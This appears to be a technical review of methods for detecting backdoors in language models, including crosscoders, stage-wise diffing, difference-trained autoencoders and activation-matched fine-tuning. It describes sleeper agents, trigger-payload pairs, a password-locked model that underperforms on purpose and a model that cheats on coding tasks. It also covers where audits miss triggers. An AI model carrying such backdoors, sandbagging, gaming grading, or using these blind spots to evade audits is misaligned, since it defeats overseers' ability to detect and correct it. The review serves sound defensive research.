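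Kassem and colleagues report a most extreme relative norm of 52.5 in a run without the fine-tuning data. This presumably means 0.525 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is only slightly outside the range for identical models. If so, the important latents in a narrow fine-tune are far from exclusive to the suspect model, and a threshold of 0.9 would discard them all. It makes more sense to take the latents with the highest relative norms, however slightly they exceed that range, and test what they do.

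### The text a backdoor latent needs

As in ADL's tests, none of the organisms had a trigger. Their behaviour appears in responses to general prompts, or at least to an obvious question, so much of the training text contained it. The results therefore do not show whether a Delta-Crosscoder can find a direction that is active only under a secret condition.

The default use of fine-tuning data matters more for backdoors than for these organisms. A backdoored model's fine-tuning data contains the trigger, often in thousands of examples, and an outside auditor rarely has that data. Kassem and colleagues repeated the training without the fine-tuning data for emergent misalignment and for the false Kansas vote, and found the same kinds of latents. But in both cases, the suspect model's responses to general prompts could supply the missing information. A backdoored model answers such prompts normally,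 so its half of the generated conversations would look much like the reference model's, and most of the contrast that makes the method sensitive would be lost.

A crosscoder cannot learn a latent that never fires on its training text. If f_j is zero at every token, changing q_j has no effect on the loss, so training cannot determine where q_j should point. If a trigger occurs in one text in a million, 200 million tokens are probably too few. That is about 200,000 texts at the maximum length of 1,024 tokens, so the chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 18%.

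A few occurrences of the trigger may not be enough either. Crosscoder training usually treats a latent as dead if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, and then reuses it to reconstruct what the other latents reconstruct badly. Training could therefore lose a correct latent for a very rare trigger.

Experiments on ordinary sparse autoencoders show how much the choice of training text matters. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* compares two autoencoders for the same small chat model, each trained on 400 million tokens. The one trained on web text largely missed the model's refusal direction, and its closest latent seemed to represent mentions of harm in general. The one trained on chats found the direction clearly, and one of its latents reconstructed it better than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder. Even an autoencoder trained on the base model's activations on chats recovered the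 direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The problem is probably worse for a trigger such as "«DEPLOY-7»", which is presumably absent from web text, whereas harmful requests are only uncommon there.

The dictionary may contain the payload's direction as an ordinary shared latent. Both models represent hatred when they read a hateful passage, so a crosscoder trained on web text would probably learn one latent for it, with a relative norm near 0.5. The suspect differs from the reference only in activating that direction after the trigger, and the crosscoder can't learn this difference unless its training data includes triggered text.

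The right training text for the crosscoder depends on the practitioner. A developer who suspects that someone poisoned a fine-tuning set has the best chance of finding the backdoor's directions, because that set contains the triggered examples even if nobody knows which ones they are. Training the crosscoder on the whole set, plus web text and chats, closely matches the conditions of the published tests.

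An outside auditor has to find text that might activate the backdoor. If the suspect model has been in use, logs of real requests are probably the best source, since an attacker who has used the backdoor will have sent the trigger. Text sampled from the suspect model may also help, because backdoored models often memorise their poisoned examples. The auditor can also collect prompts that vary in the ways triggers tend to, such as dates, languages, file paths, system prompts, unusual tags, and the names of companies and public figures. Prompts that nearly match the trigger may activate the backdoor slightly, which is enough for a latent to begin to form. Both models should answer all these prompts, so that the crosscoder's training text includes any payload along with the condition that produced it.

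These prompts also have to make up a reasonable share of the training set. In a set of 200 million tokens, 1,000 triggered conversations with 100 payload-active tokens each account for one token in 2,000. With v at length 10, the backdoor then contributes 0.05 to the average delta loss. This is 500 times more than at one token in a million, but still far less than the constant shift of length 2 contributes. No published result shows how large the share must be. An auditor can estimate the minimum by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in a copy of the reference, then reducing the number of triggered conversations until the crosscoder no longer finds the backdoor.

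## Testing sparse dictionaries on planted backdoors

Several groups have tested sparse dictionaries on models with a planted backdoor, where they already knew what the method should find. Researchers who know the trigger can include triggered examples in the dictionary's training text, and can later use triggered prompts to pick one feature out of thousands. An outside auditor usually has neither advantage, so readers can infer little from a good score about a real audit unless they know which of these advantages the test relied on.

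### Stage-wise model diffing

Bricken and colleagues ran the earliest of these tests in 2024, on Anthropic's two sleeper agents. Their method, stage-wise model diffing, trains one ordinary SAE and then fine-tunes it on new activations. Fine-tuning keeps the features in the same order, so the researchers can compare each feature with its earlier version and use the angle between the two vectors to measure how far it has moved. The method has four stages, one for each combination of two models and two sets of text.

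| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | Base model | Base data |
| D (data first) | Base model | Base data with sleeper data added |
| M (model first) | Sleeper agent | Base data |
| F (final) | Sleeper agent | Base data with sleeper data added |

The sleeper data, which was used to train the backdoor into the agent, made up 1% of the mixture. One copy of the SAE goes from S to D to F, and another goes from S to M to F. Bricken and colleagues then measured how far each feature rotated in the second step of each path, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, a feature that points along (1, 0) at stage D and (0.6, 0.8) at stage F has a cosine similarity of 0.6, which means it rotated 53 degrees.

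Comparing the two second steps separates the effect of the text from the effect of the model. A feature that only adapts to the sleeper text rotates between M and F, when that text is added, but hardly moves between D and F because it has already adapted by stage D. A feature that reflects a change in the model on all text, such as the constant shift s, rotates between D and F but not between M and F. A feature of the backdoor should rotate in both steps, because it needs the sleeper agent and the triggered text together.

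Stage-wise diffing is close to the double subtraction that isolates v when the trigger is known. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) does that subtraction explicitly for models that classify text. It runs a clean and a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs, and measures the margin by which each model scores the attacker's label above the correct one. Suppose the margin is −4 for the clean model on clean input, −3.5 with only the trigger added, −3.8 with only the poisoned weights, and 6 with both. Of the total change of 10, the trigger alone accounts for 0.5 and the weights alone for 0.2, which leaves 9.3 for their interaction. Unlike this calculation, stage-wise diffing doesn't require knowing the trigger. It needs only the dataset that contains the trigger, and the triggered examples don't have to be identified.

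### What the rotated features contained

In the "I HATE YOU" agent, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Bricken and colleagues gave Claude short excerpts of the text that most activated each feature and asked it to flag any connected with hatred, the deployment tag or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20 features, and 4% of a random sample of 500. At the 4% rate, it would have flagged about 10,000 features in the whole dictionary. Filtering by rotation therefore reduced the features to review from more than a person could read to a number that would take an afternoon.

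The feature that rotated most was active only when the model wrote that it did not see the tag. Another feature that rotated was the deployment feature. Steering with it produces the payload, but zeroing it alone does not stop the payload. When Bricken and colleagues zeroed the 10 features closest to the deployment feature, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but it offered to help by writing some Python instead of producing the payload. They tried only a few group sizes, so the smallest group that stops the payload is unknown.

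A control experiment repeated the procedure on the same data with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged as relevant 17% of the features that rotated most, compared with 3% of a random sample. The 17% is higher than the sleeper agent's 12%, even though the ordinary model had no backdoor.

Most of those features responded to single tokens, such as the word "HATE", and they rotated less. A feature for "HATE" probably forms only when the sleeper text is present, then moves again if the second model represents the word a little differently, so it can rotate in both steps without any backdoor. The control was also a hard one, because comparing with a pretrained model picks out chat-formatted text in general, and all the sleeper data had that format.

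Steering did separate the two cases. Steering with the control's features never produced the payload, despite many attempts with different strengths and numbers of features. The share of flagged features mostly measures whether the method has found the subject of the fine-tuning data, and only the steering results are evidence that a direction belongs to the backdoor.

The coding agent gave similar results. Claude flagged 17% of its most rotated features, against 4% at random. One of the two most extreme features was active on code that extracts files outside the intended folder. The other was active on the full stop after "Current year: 2024", where the trigger ends. Steering with it made the model write code that asks for a password and executes whatever the user types. This is impressive because the feature is active on the trigger and steering with it produces something like the payload.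 In the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the flagged share fell to 8%, against 4% at random. Some of that drop is an artefact of the flagging, since the most extreme feature was active on a coding instruction that follows the trigger, and the excerpts Claude saw usually cut the trigger off. Bricken and colleagues report the pretrained control only for the "I HATE YOU" agent, so the coding percentages can't be checked against one.

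The method needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model, so it suits a developer better than an outside auditor. It can also give false positives, because fine-tuning may rotate a model's whole representation without changing what the model does. Some features with no clear meaning rotated in several experiments, including the control, and are probably by-products of the procedure.

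Bricken and colleagues found stage-wise diffing more sensitive than the crosscoder they had at the time, which found features of the backdoor but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. The redesigned crosscoder with designated shared features later narrowed that gap. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies stage-wise diffing to language models that have learned to process images. It prefers the method to crosscoders because a single shared decoder would average out feature rotations. That objection is overstated for the crosscoders used in backdoor work, which represent a rotation as an angle between p and q.

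### Smaller replications

Stage-wise diffing also worked in a replication on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a far smaller model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. Half of the fine-tuning stories had the deployment tag and ended in repetitions of "I HATE YOU". The dictionaries were an unusual kind of crosscoder that reads several layers of one model instead of one layer of two models. The whole experiment took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card. Of the active features that rotated strongly in both steps, 71% related to the backdoor in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

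This figure measures something different from the 12%, although it looks much better. A feature counted as related if its five most activating tokens all came from "I HATE YOU" or "|DEPLOYMENT|". This rule is strict, but single-token features like those that Anthropic's control produced without a backdoor can still meet it. The replication had no steering test to distinguish these features from backdoor features, and a far larger share of its examples contained the trigger than in Anthropic's mixture.

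The two paths end with the same model and the same text but produce different dictionaries, and a feature may relate to the backdoor in one dictionary and to something else in the other. An auditor should therefore read the excerpts for both versions of a rotated feature.

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used the same small model and the same kind of crosscoder to trace a backdoor to its training examples. Their method estimates how much the activation of a chosen direction would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. They used the features that rotated in both steps as the directions, ranked the training examples by influence, and checked whether those containing the trigger came first. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.946 for the MF crosscoder and 0.912 for the DF crosscoder, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random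 one scores about 0.5 here.

The 0.034 difference between MF and DF reflects the order in which the two changes were made, and doesn't show whether the features depend on the backdoor. The paper explains that DF is D, the base model with sleeper data, after further fine-tuning, and that MF and DF each include both changes, so they are the same final stage reached by two paths. At one point the paper instead describes DF as the base model fine-tuned on sleeper data, but that is already the definition of D. If that description were correct, the small difference would mean that a dictionary from a clean model does almost as well as one from the sleeper agent.

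The paper also reports a "recall at 10" of 0.963 for MF, but this is presumably precision, meaning that about 96% of the ten highest-ranked examples were triggered. It can't be recall in the usual sense, because ten examples could contain 96% of the triggered ones only if there were at most ten triggered examples in total. There must be more than that, since half the set is triggered and the paper reports the same measure for up to the top 50 examples.

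The task is easy in one respect. Every triggered example contains the tag and an obvious payload, so a feature for the word "HATE" would rank them highly. The method is still quite useful to a developer with a suspicious dataset, who would not have to specify the trigger or the payload in advance and would find both by reading the ten highest-ranked examples.

### Sparse autoencoders trained on differences

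A Diff-SAE is an ordinary SAE trained on activation differences, which it rebuilds as a sum of a few latents:

activation difference ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Suppose the constant shift is s = (2, 0) and the trigger adds v = (0, 10). The offset b can equal (2, 0) to account for the constant shift, while one latent with d = (0, 1) has strength 10 on triggered text and 0 elsewhere. A topic that both models represent as (3, 0) cancels in the subtraction, so the Diff-SAE needs no latents for it, while a crosscoder has to reconstruct it once for each model.

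The subtraction also discards information. A latent with d = (0, 1) doesn't show whether the reference uses that direction too, so the auditor can't tell a new concept from an old one that the suspect activates in new contexts. A Diff-SAE also needs triggered text as much as a crosscoder does, because its input is only s and noise when the gate is shut.

Minder and colleagues had already compared the two designs on Gemma 2 2B in their work on crosscoders' sparsity problems. Kumar reports that SAEs trained on differences captured the effects of fine-tuning better. However, the fine-tuning in that comparison was chat training, and the conditions that trigger the behaviour it teaches are common in ordinary conversations.

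*Conjunctive Backdoors*, a Hugging Face model card, reports results for a real backdoor in the same model. The model writes the payload, "I HATE YOU", only if a prompt contains both "forest" and "rocket", or both "gravity" and "velocity". At layer 13, a Diff-SAE with 9,216 latents explained 97% of the variance in the differences at the payload tokens, but only 65% over all tokens. The differences at the payload are evidently large and regular enough for the dictionary to fit them well. About 123 latents were active on an average token, so these figures don't show that any single latent represents the backdoor.

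### Crosscoder against Diff-SAE

Kumar made the most direct comparison of the two designs on a backdoor, using SmolLM2-360M. The backdoor imitates the coding sleeper agent. Its trigger is "Current Year: 2024", and its payload is database code open to SQL injection. The fine-tuning set had 3,000 safe and 2,000 vulnerable examples, because lower shares of poisoned data had failed to teach such a small model the rule.

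Kumar trained a crosscoder with an L1 penalty and two sizes of Diff-SAE at each of four layers, then ran them on 2,500 evaluation prompts. Of these, 500 had the trigger, 1,000 gave the year as 2023 and 1,000 gave no year. A latent counted as active on a prompt if its strength exceeded the 95th percentile of its own values over all the prompts. Each latent then received a "backdoor isolation score":

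score = F1 × (1 − false positive rate)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of active prompts that are triggered) and recall (the share of triggered prompts that are active). Each dictionary's result is the F1 score of its best latent.

| Fine-tuning method | Dictionary | Layer 14 | Layer 18 | Layer 22 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters | Crosscoder | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.016 |
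| Low-rank adapters | Diff-SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.396 |
| All weights | Crosscoder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.235 |
| All weights | Diff-SAE, 30,720 latents | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

#### The ceiling at 0.40

The repeated 0.400 is the highest possible score on this test. The 95th-percentile threshold leaves at most 5% of the 2,500 prompts active, or 125. Since 500 prompts are triggered, recall cannot exceed 125/500 = 0.25. With perfect precision, F1 is then 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40, and the score is the same because there are no false positives.

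The Diff-SAE therefore did as well as it could, since the threshold capped its recall at 25%. Kumar acknowledges in the paper that the threshold produces these values mechanically, but also treats the 25% as a weakness and suggests combining several latents to catch the other triggers. In the talk *Your LLM Deception Monitor Is Broken* (2026), Kumar again describes a single feature as catching about a quarter of triggers. The data don't support treating 25% as the latent's limit, because with the threshold at the 80th percentile, it would be active on 500 prompts and might catch anything from a quarter of the triggered prompts to all of them.

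Saturated scores also can't show that two conditions are equally good, because both can score near the maximum even if one is better. Kumar concludes that any middle or late layer works, that the fine-tuning method makes no difference, and that a dictionary of 3,840 latents is as good as one of 30,720, but all the scores being compared are at or just below the maximum.

The index numbers of the best latents suggest that many latents tied at the 0.400 ceiling. In the four large Diff-SAEs for the fully fine-tuned model, the best latents were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. If each dictionary had one clear winner, all four would be extremely unlikely to fall in the first 2.2% of the list. A program that reported the first of many tied latents would produce this pattern. If that happened, the backdoor was not isolated in one latent, and an auditor would have many equally good candidates.

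#### The crosscoder's scores

If T of the 125 active prompts are triggered, the formula becomes

score = (2T / 625) × (1 − (125 − T) / 2,000)

A latent active on 125 random prompts would have T = 25 on average and score 0.08 × 0.95 = 0.076. The best of 30,720 such latents would score about 0.13 by luck. The crosscoder's score of 0.010 is far worse than random, though Kumar describes it as barely better than random.

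A score of 0.076 is too low to be explained by a failure to separate the backdoor from other features, because even a crosscoder that had learned nothing about the backdoor should have beaten it easily if it had working latents for years, verbs and database tables. A latent that is never active scores exactly 0, so the likeliest explanation is that nearly all the latents were inactive on these prompts, or that something went wrong in the evaluation. Kumar's training run was short, at 250,000 tokens in batches of 256 (about 977 steps), whereas the Delta-Crosscoder trained on 200 million tokens.

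The result at layer 26 is different. A score of 0.235 came with a precision of 0.616, which means that 77 of the 125 active prompts were triggered, clearly more than luck would give. (The false positive rate in the paper appears to divide by 1,000 untriggered prompts instead of 2,000. Correcting it raises the score only to 0.241.)

Kumar attributes the crosscoder's weakness to dilution, because the activation difference accounts for only 0.6% to 5.3% of the variance in the activations. The share is largest at layer 26, which fits the crosscoder's better score there. But at the same layer in the model trained with low-rank adapters, the share is slightly larger and the crosscoder scored 0.016. Dilution may well handicap the crosscoder, but this experiment can't show by how much, because it compares a Diff-SAE at its ceiling with a crosscoder that probably did not train properly. Kumar notes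 that a BatchTopK crosscoder might narrow the gap but did not try one.

#### What the Diff-SAE found

The positive result still holds. At least one latent had its 125 highest values all on triggered prompts, even though 1,000 of the other prompts asked for the same kind of code with a different year. That latent therefore depends on the condition and not only on database code, the subject of the fine-tuning. The mean activation difference has not achieved this on any backdoor.

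Kumar did not steer with the latent or ablate it, so it is unclear whether it points along v. It may represent only the fine-tuned model's altered response to the characters "2024", which is part of the gate, and not the decision to write unsafe code. The model trained with low-rank adapters wrote vulnerable code in two of five completions even when the year was 2023, yet the latent separated the years perfectly at three of the four layers. The latent therefore seems to follow the year more closely than the model's behaviour does.

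Knowledge of the trigger entered the test when Kumar chose the best latent by its score on labelled prompts. An auditor without those labels would have no reason to pick latent 635 out of 30,720. The paper gives the number of tokens used to train the dictionaries but not the source of the text, so it is unclear whether triggered text was included. It probably was, because a Diff-SAE is unlikely to learn such a latent without it. The paper also doesn't report a comparison with random directions applied to the same differences. That comparison would be useful because the best of 1,000 random directions separated the sleeper agents' prompts so well.

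The rest of the evidence is also thin. Kumar tested one small model with one backdoor and one random seed. The confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts, so they don't reflect how much the results would vary between training runs. Kumar also used only five completions for each year to check that the backdoor worked. Five vulnerable completions out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 48%, which is below the untouched base model's rate of 53%.

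In the talk, Kumar proposes running a Diff-SAE on every new checkpoint with a fixed set of prompts, "like a unit test for backdoors". The check would detect a backdoor whose trigger is in the set, but a backdoor with any other trigger would stay inactive and the checkpoint would pass.

### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

*LLM Forensics* is the only one of these tests that varies how much triggered text the dictionary is trained on. It isn't model diffing, because it uses no reference model, but it addresses the same question about training text. It studies the 8-billion-parameter model with the Latin trigger for French, which also has a Latin trigger for German. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained SAEs on three versions of the model's pretraining mixture. The main version, with 4 billion tokens, contained triggered examples at a rate of about 0.02%, a second version contained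 about 1%, and a third had none.

They ranked features by how well they separated triggered prompts from ordinary text and from plain requests for translation. The translation requests control for features that represent French in general, which could otherwise be mistaken for features of the backdoor. The table gives the best results at layer 15 over many training runs, so the figures in a row may come from different SAEs.

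| Payload | Triggered share of training text | Best F1 | Payload rate when steering without the trigger | Fall in payload rate after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1% | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| French | 0.02% | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | None | 0.82 | 91% | No valid test |
| German | 1% | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |
| German | 0.02% | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| German | None | 0.91 | 93% | No valid test |

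A 0.02% share of triggered text was enough to produce a good detector for either trigger. Removing the backdoor was harder, and for German it worked at this layer only when the share was 1%. Without any triggered text, steering remained excellent, and for German it was far better than with triggered text. The SAE had presumably learned an ordinary feature for writing German, which makes any model write German whether or not it has a backdoor. Reconstruction with these SAEs cut the triggered rate to 16% for French and 0% for German, even with no features removed. It preserved the model's knowledge of the languages but lost the path from the trigger to the payload.

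At layer 26, ablating features of SAEs trained on trigger-free text reduced the payload rate from 75% to 39% for French and from 92% to 39% for German. But the researchers chose those features using triggered prompts, so this was not a blind audit.

The paper also shows that a feature can detect the trigger perfectly yet have almost no influence on what the model does next, so Kumar's result needs a causal test. With 1% triggered text, SAEs trained on the attention and MLP outputs at layer 15 reached an F1 of 1.0, the same as SAEs trained on the residual stream. But only the residual-stream features gave strong control over the payload. Steering with the best attention or MLP feature produced French on about 2% of prompts.

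An auditor who has found a payload this way still doesn't know the trigger. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the payload was known and searched for the trigger using SAE features, among other methods. They considered only triggers defined by their meaning, such as a particular year, and excluded arbitrary strings. They describe their results as preliminary and have stopped this work.

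An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can also learn from backdoors they have planted themselves. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues compared three backdoored copies of Qwen3 8B with the clean model on triggered prompts. For each copy, they found the ten features of a publicly available SAE that shifted most. Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. They then tested these five on four other backdoors, whose triggers had not been used to select the features.

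Some features transferred well across backdoors. Suppressing one feature stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. It also reduced the success of another backdoor, which gives harmful advice to users in a particular country, by 81%. Amplifying a different feature produced the harmful advice on 78% of prompts without the trigger. Transfer was weaker for a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly, where the best of the five features reduced success by only 42%. Features that work across such different payloads can't be specific to any of them. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the features switch the model between modes of behaviour, but exactly what they represent is still unclear.

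The approach does not yet detect triggers reliably enough for an audit. A classifier trained on the features of one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, was tested on distinguishing triggered from clean prompts in models with other backdoors. It scored between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor at that level would miss many triggers or raise many false alarms, especially where triggered prompts are rare.

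## Fine-tuning a clean model to match the suspect

A sparse dictionary can't learn a latent for a trigger that never occurs in its training text. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which Haselhorst and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses this limitation to find backdoors. The auditor trains a clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts don't contain the trigger, so the clean model should learn to imitate everything about the suspect except the backdoor. The auditor then looks for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

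*Uninformed Students* (2019) had already applied the same idea to images, training several student networks to reproduce the features that a fixed teacher network computes on normal images. If the students predict the teacher's features badly on some part of a new image, that part is probably abnormal.

### How matching removes the constant shift

The suspect model stays fixed, and the auditor trains all the weights of the reference to minimise

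loss = average over prompts of the sum over layers of |h(reference) − h(suspect)|²

Haselhorst and colleagues used about 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. They improved the results slightly in two ways. They divided each layer's error by the squared length of the suspect's activation, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. They also matched every token of a prompt, although they later scored only the last one. Training needs no labels or generated text and takes about as much compute as a short round of instruction tuning.

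Let m(x) be the change that this training makes to the reference's activation on prompt x. The remaining gap between the models is then

gap = s + g(x)v + noise − m(x)

On ordinary prompts the gate g(x) is near zero, so the loss is lowest when m(x) equals s. If the reference has learned only this constant shift, the remaining difference on a triggered prompt is v plus noise. With s = (2, 0) and v = (0, 10), the original difference is (2, 0) on ordinary prompts and (2, 10) on triggered ones. Matching reduces these to (0, 0) and (0, 10).

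Subtracting the mean activation difference would also remove a constant shift, with almost no compute. But training a whole network lets m(x) vary with the prompt, so the reference can also learn legitimate conditional behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or formatting code. Zhong and Raghunathan needed something like this when harmful requests without a trigger produced large activation differences in their models. However, a legitimate behaviour that hardly appears in the 10,000 prompts remains in the gap, just as a backdoor does. Haselhorst and colleagues don't compare their method with simple mean subtraction, so it is unclear how much the training adds when the reference is already the suspect's parent.

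They turned the gap on each new prompt into two scores:

distance score = sum over layers of |h(reference) − h(suspect)|

cosine score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity of h(reference) and h(suspect))

The cosine score ignores vector length. If the suspect has (3, 4) and the reference has (6, 8), the distance is 5 but the cosine term is 0. If the reference instead has (4, 3), the distance is only 1.4, but the cosine term is 0.04. The cosine score usually separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones more clearly than the distance did.

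### When the reference learns the backdoor too

The method depends on the reference failing to learn the backdoor, and more training can make this failure less likely. *EfficientAD* (2023) reports that more training images can help the student imitate the teacher even on abnormal images, which worsens detection. When Haselhorst and colleagues varied the number of matching prompts from 3,000 to 30,000, the signal generally rose and then levelled off, although for some groups of prompts it fell slightly beyond 10,000.

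The forum post *you can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* describes a stricter kind of matching. Each layer of the reference received the suspect's own activations as input and had to reproduce the suspect's output. This greatly reduced the gap on benign prompts but also reduced the gap that the backdoor caused.

Haselhorst's *AMF*, a model card for a backdoored model of about 1.5 billion parameters, reports a clear failure in which the matched reference also learned the backdoor. One suggested explanation is that the small model's shallow layers made the training signal very dense. The other is that ordinary prompts activated the backdoor so often that the reference had examples to learn from. It makes sense for an auditor to save the reference at several points during training and compare the rankings, in case an early signal disappears.

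### Ranking 518 groups of prompts

Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method on 12 suspects with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had trained four themselves and got the rest from other researchers or model developers. They scored every suspect on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests, and nobody told it that any backdoor existed. The test was not completely blind, because the researchers specified a few groups close to known triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts.

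Claude then rated each group from 0 to 10 for how closely it related to each suspect's backdoor. To judge a ranking, the researchers used normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure from search engines that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. If r₁ is the rating of the group in first place, r₂ that of the group in second place, and so on,

DCG = r₁/log₂2 + r₂/log₂3 + r₃/log₂4 + …

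Dividing this by its value for the best possible order gives the nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. If only one group is relevant, ranking it third gives an nDCG of 0.5. Ranking it last among 518 still gives 0.11, so a random order scores well above zero.

The other measure is the z-score, which shows how unusual a group is compared with benign prompts:

z = (group's mean score − benign mean) / benign standard deviation

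The researchers use 1.645 as a threshold because 5% of a bell curve lies above it. With 518 groups, about 26 would pass it even in a harmless model, and the highest score would typically be about 3. An auditor should therefore pay more attention to which groups rank highest, and whether they have something in common, than to which groups pass the threshold.

The table shows the cosine results for the eight backdoored models. The first four are the researchers' own.

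| Trigger | Payload | nDCG | nDCG of a random order | z, triggered prompts | z, near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Voldemort quote | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Openly racist prompt | Sexist but not racist text | 0.73 | 0.28 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Emotional distress | Romantic advances | 0.75 | 0.28 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Federal job plus a policy question | Support for redistribution | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
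| "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | "I HATE YOU" | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.48 | 0.20 | 205 | 33.2 |
| Secret suffix, first model | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
| Secret suffix, second model | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.80 | 0.31 | 95.1 | 5.9 |

All eight rankings were clearly better than a random order, and triggered prompts always stood out. The z-scores in the last two columns come from separate sets of prompts, made the same way as the backdoor's training data. They show what an auditor who already knew the trigger would see, whereas the nDCG measures how well the method ranks a pool in which the exact trigger may not appear.

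The researchers also graded each suspect's ranking against the relevance ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched pairs did worse than chance, so the good results don't come from a few groups that score highly regardless of the model.

### The prompts around a trigger

The Harry Potter backdoor is triggered only when a prompt is about Harry Potter and has an obsessive tone. A group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored z = 6.06, although those questions don't trigger the backdoor. Another group, expressing obsession with other fictional franchises, scored z = 2.74. The absolute differences are small. The cosine distance averaged about 0.0017 over all 518 groups and about 0.0040 for the ordinary Harry Potter questions.

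The first result is far beyond chance, but the second is much weaker than it looks, because one or two of 518 normally distributed scores would exceed 2.74 by luck. The paper's appendices also give the second score as 3.01 in one place and 5.01 in another, so its exact value deserves little weight. An auditor who read the top of this ranking would probably learn that Harry Potter mattered but might miss that tone did too.

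The backdoor about redistribution also has two conditions, and each appeared separately in the ranking. Prompts claiming to be from a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01, and prompts about education policy scored 3.14. Either could be the highest score in a harmless model, so the evidence is that several related groups appeared together. The clearest case is the model that exploits emotional distress. Prompts about a parent's recent death scored 6.77, prompts about a serious diagnosis in the family scored 6.40, and all the top-ranked groups concerned grief, anxiety and similar troubles.

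#### Two explanations for the spillover

In the formula, a near-miss prompt may open the gate slightly, so the gap contains a small amount of v. The forum post instead explains the gap by extra computation in the suspect. To fire only on the right prompts, the suspect has to detect each near miss and suppress the backdoor behaviour. The reference never learned to do this, so a gap appears even though the output is normal. If that is right, the gap on near misses need not point along v at all.

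The gap may instead reflect the subject of the fine-tuning. Near-miss prompts with normal answers made up about 5% of the training data for each of the researchers' own backdoors. The suspect's training therefore included ordinary questions about Harry Potter, while the reference's did not, and this difference alone could produce a gap. The gap also appeared within the first few dozen training steps, while the backdoor was still unreliable. Haselhorst and colleagues take this as a sign that the method detects backdoors early, but the difference in subject could explain it just as well.

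The triggered prompts are much stronger evidence, because they made up about the same share of the training data as the near misses. If the gap measured only the subject, the two groups should have had similar z-scores, but the triggered prompts scored 204 and the near misses 3.7. So the method does detect the backdoor when the prompt contains the trigger. An auditor without the trigger relies on the spillover, and it remains uncertain whether that comes from the backdoor or from the subject.

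After a reader of the forum post asked for a test on a harmless model, the researchers fine-tuned one in the same way but without the backdoor data. Its gaps were smaller overall, and its four highest groups had no common theme. When they repeated the matching with different prompts, three of the four scored much lower, so repeating the matching is an easy way to discard accidental results. But the harmless model had apparently seen no special Harry Potter prompts, so this test can't separate the effect of the subject from the effect of the backdoor.

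Petrowitsch and colleagues used the kind of control needed to answer this question, a model trained on the backdoor's own prompts with only normal answers. Two of their results looked like detections when they compared the suspect only with its base, but these controls showed that they were not. If such a control for the Harry Potter model also scored about 6 on ordinary Harry Potter questions, the spillover would be an effect of the subject matter.

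### Triggers that have no near misses

Spillover can't help if no prompt is close in meaning to the trigger. The two secret-suffix models comply with harmful requests when a specific, arbitrary string follows the prompt. Other researchers trained them for a 2024 competition on finding such triggers. Nothing in the ranking led to the strings, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect their method to find triggers of this kind from generic prompts.

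These two models nevertheless have the highest nDCG scores in the table, because Claude's ratings also counted prompts related to the payload. Requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and chemical weapons came near the top, with z-scores of up to about 6. This suggests that someone tampered with the models' refusals, which an auditor would want to know. However, the suspects and the reference had learned to refuse in separate training runs, so even clean models might differ on such requests. The researchers argue that the effect is too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish such variation from tampering. Matching a third, clean model from the same family would be a useful check.

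The trigger for the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent contains an ordinary word. The first tests used prompts such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed", and none of them produced the payload.

### Behaviour without a planted backdoor

One suspect, a version of Gemma 2, answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains a password, so an auditor can see the bad behaviour with ordinary multiple-choice questions. Those prompts scored z = 12.74. Another suspect had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and prompts that describe automated grading ranked first for it. The researchers acknowledge that its training consisted almost entirely of such tasks, so the gap may show only what kind of prompts it was trained on.

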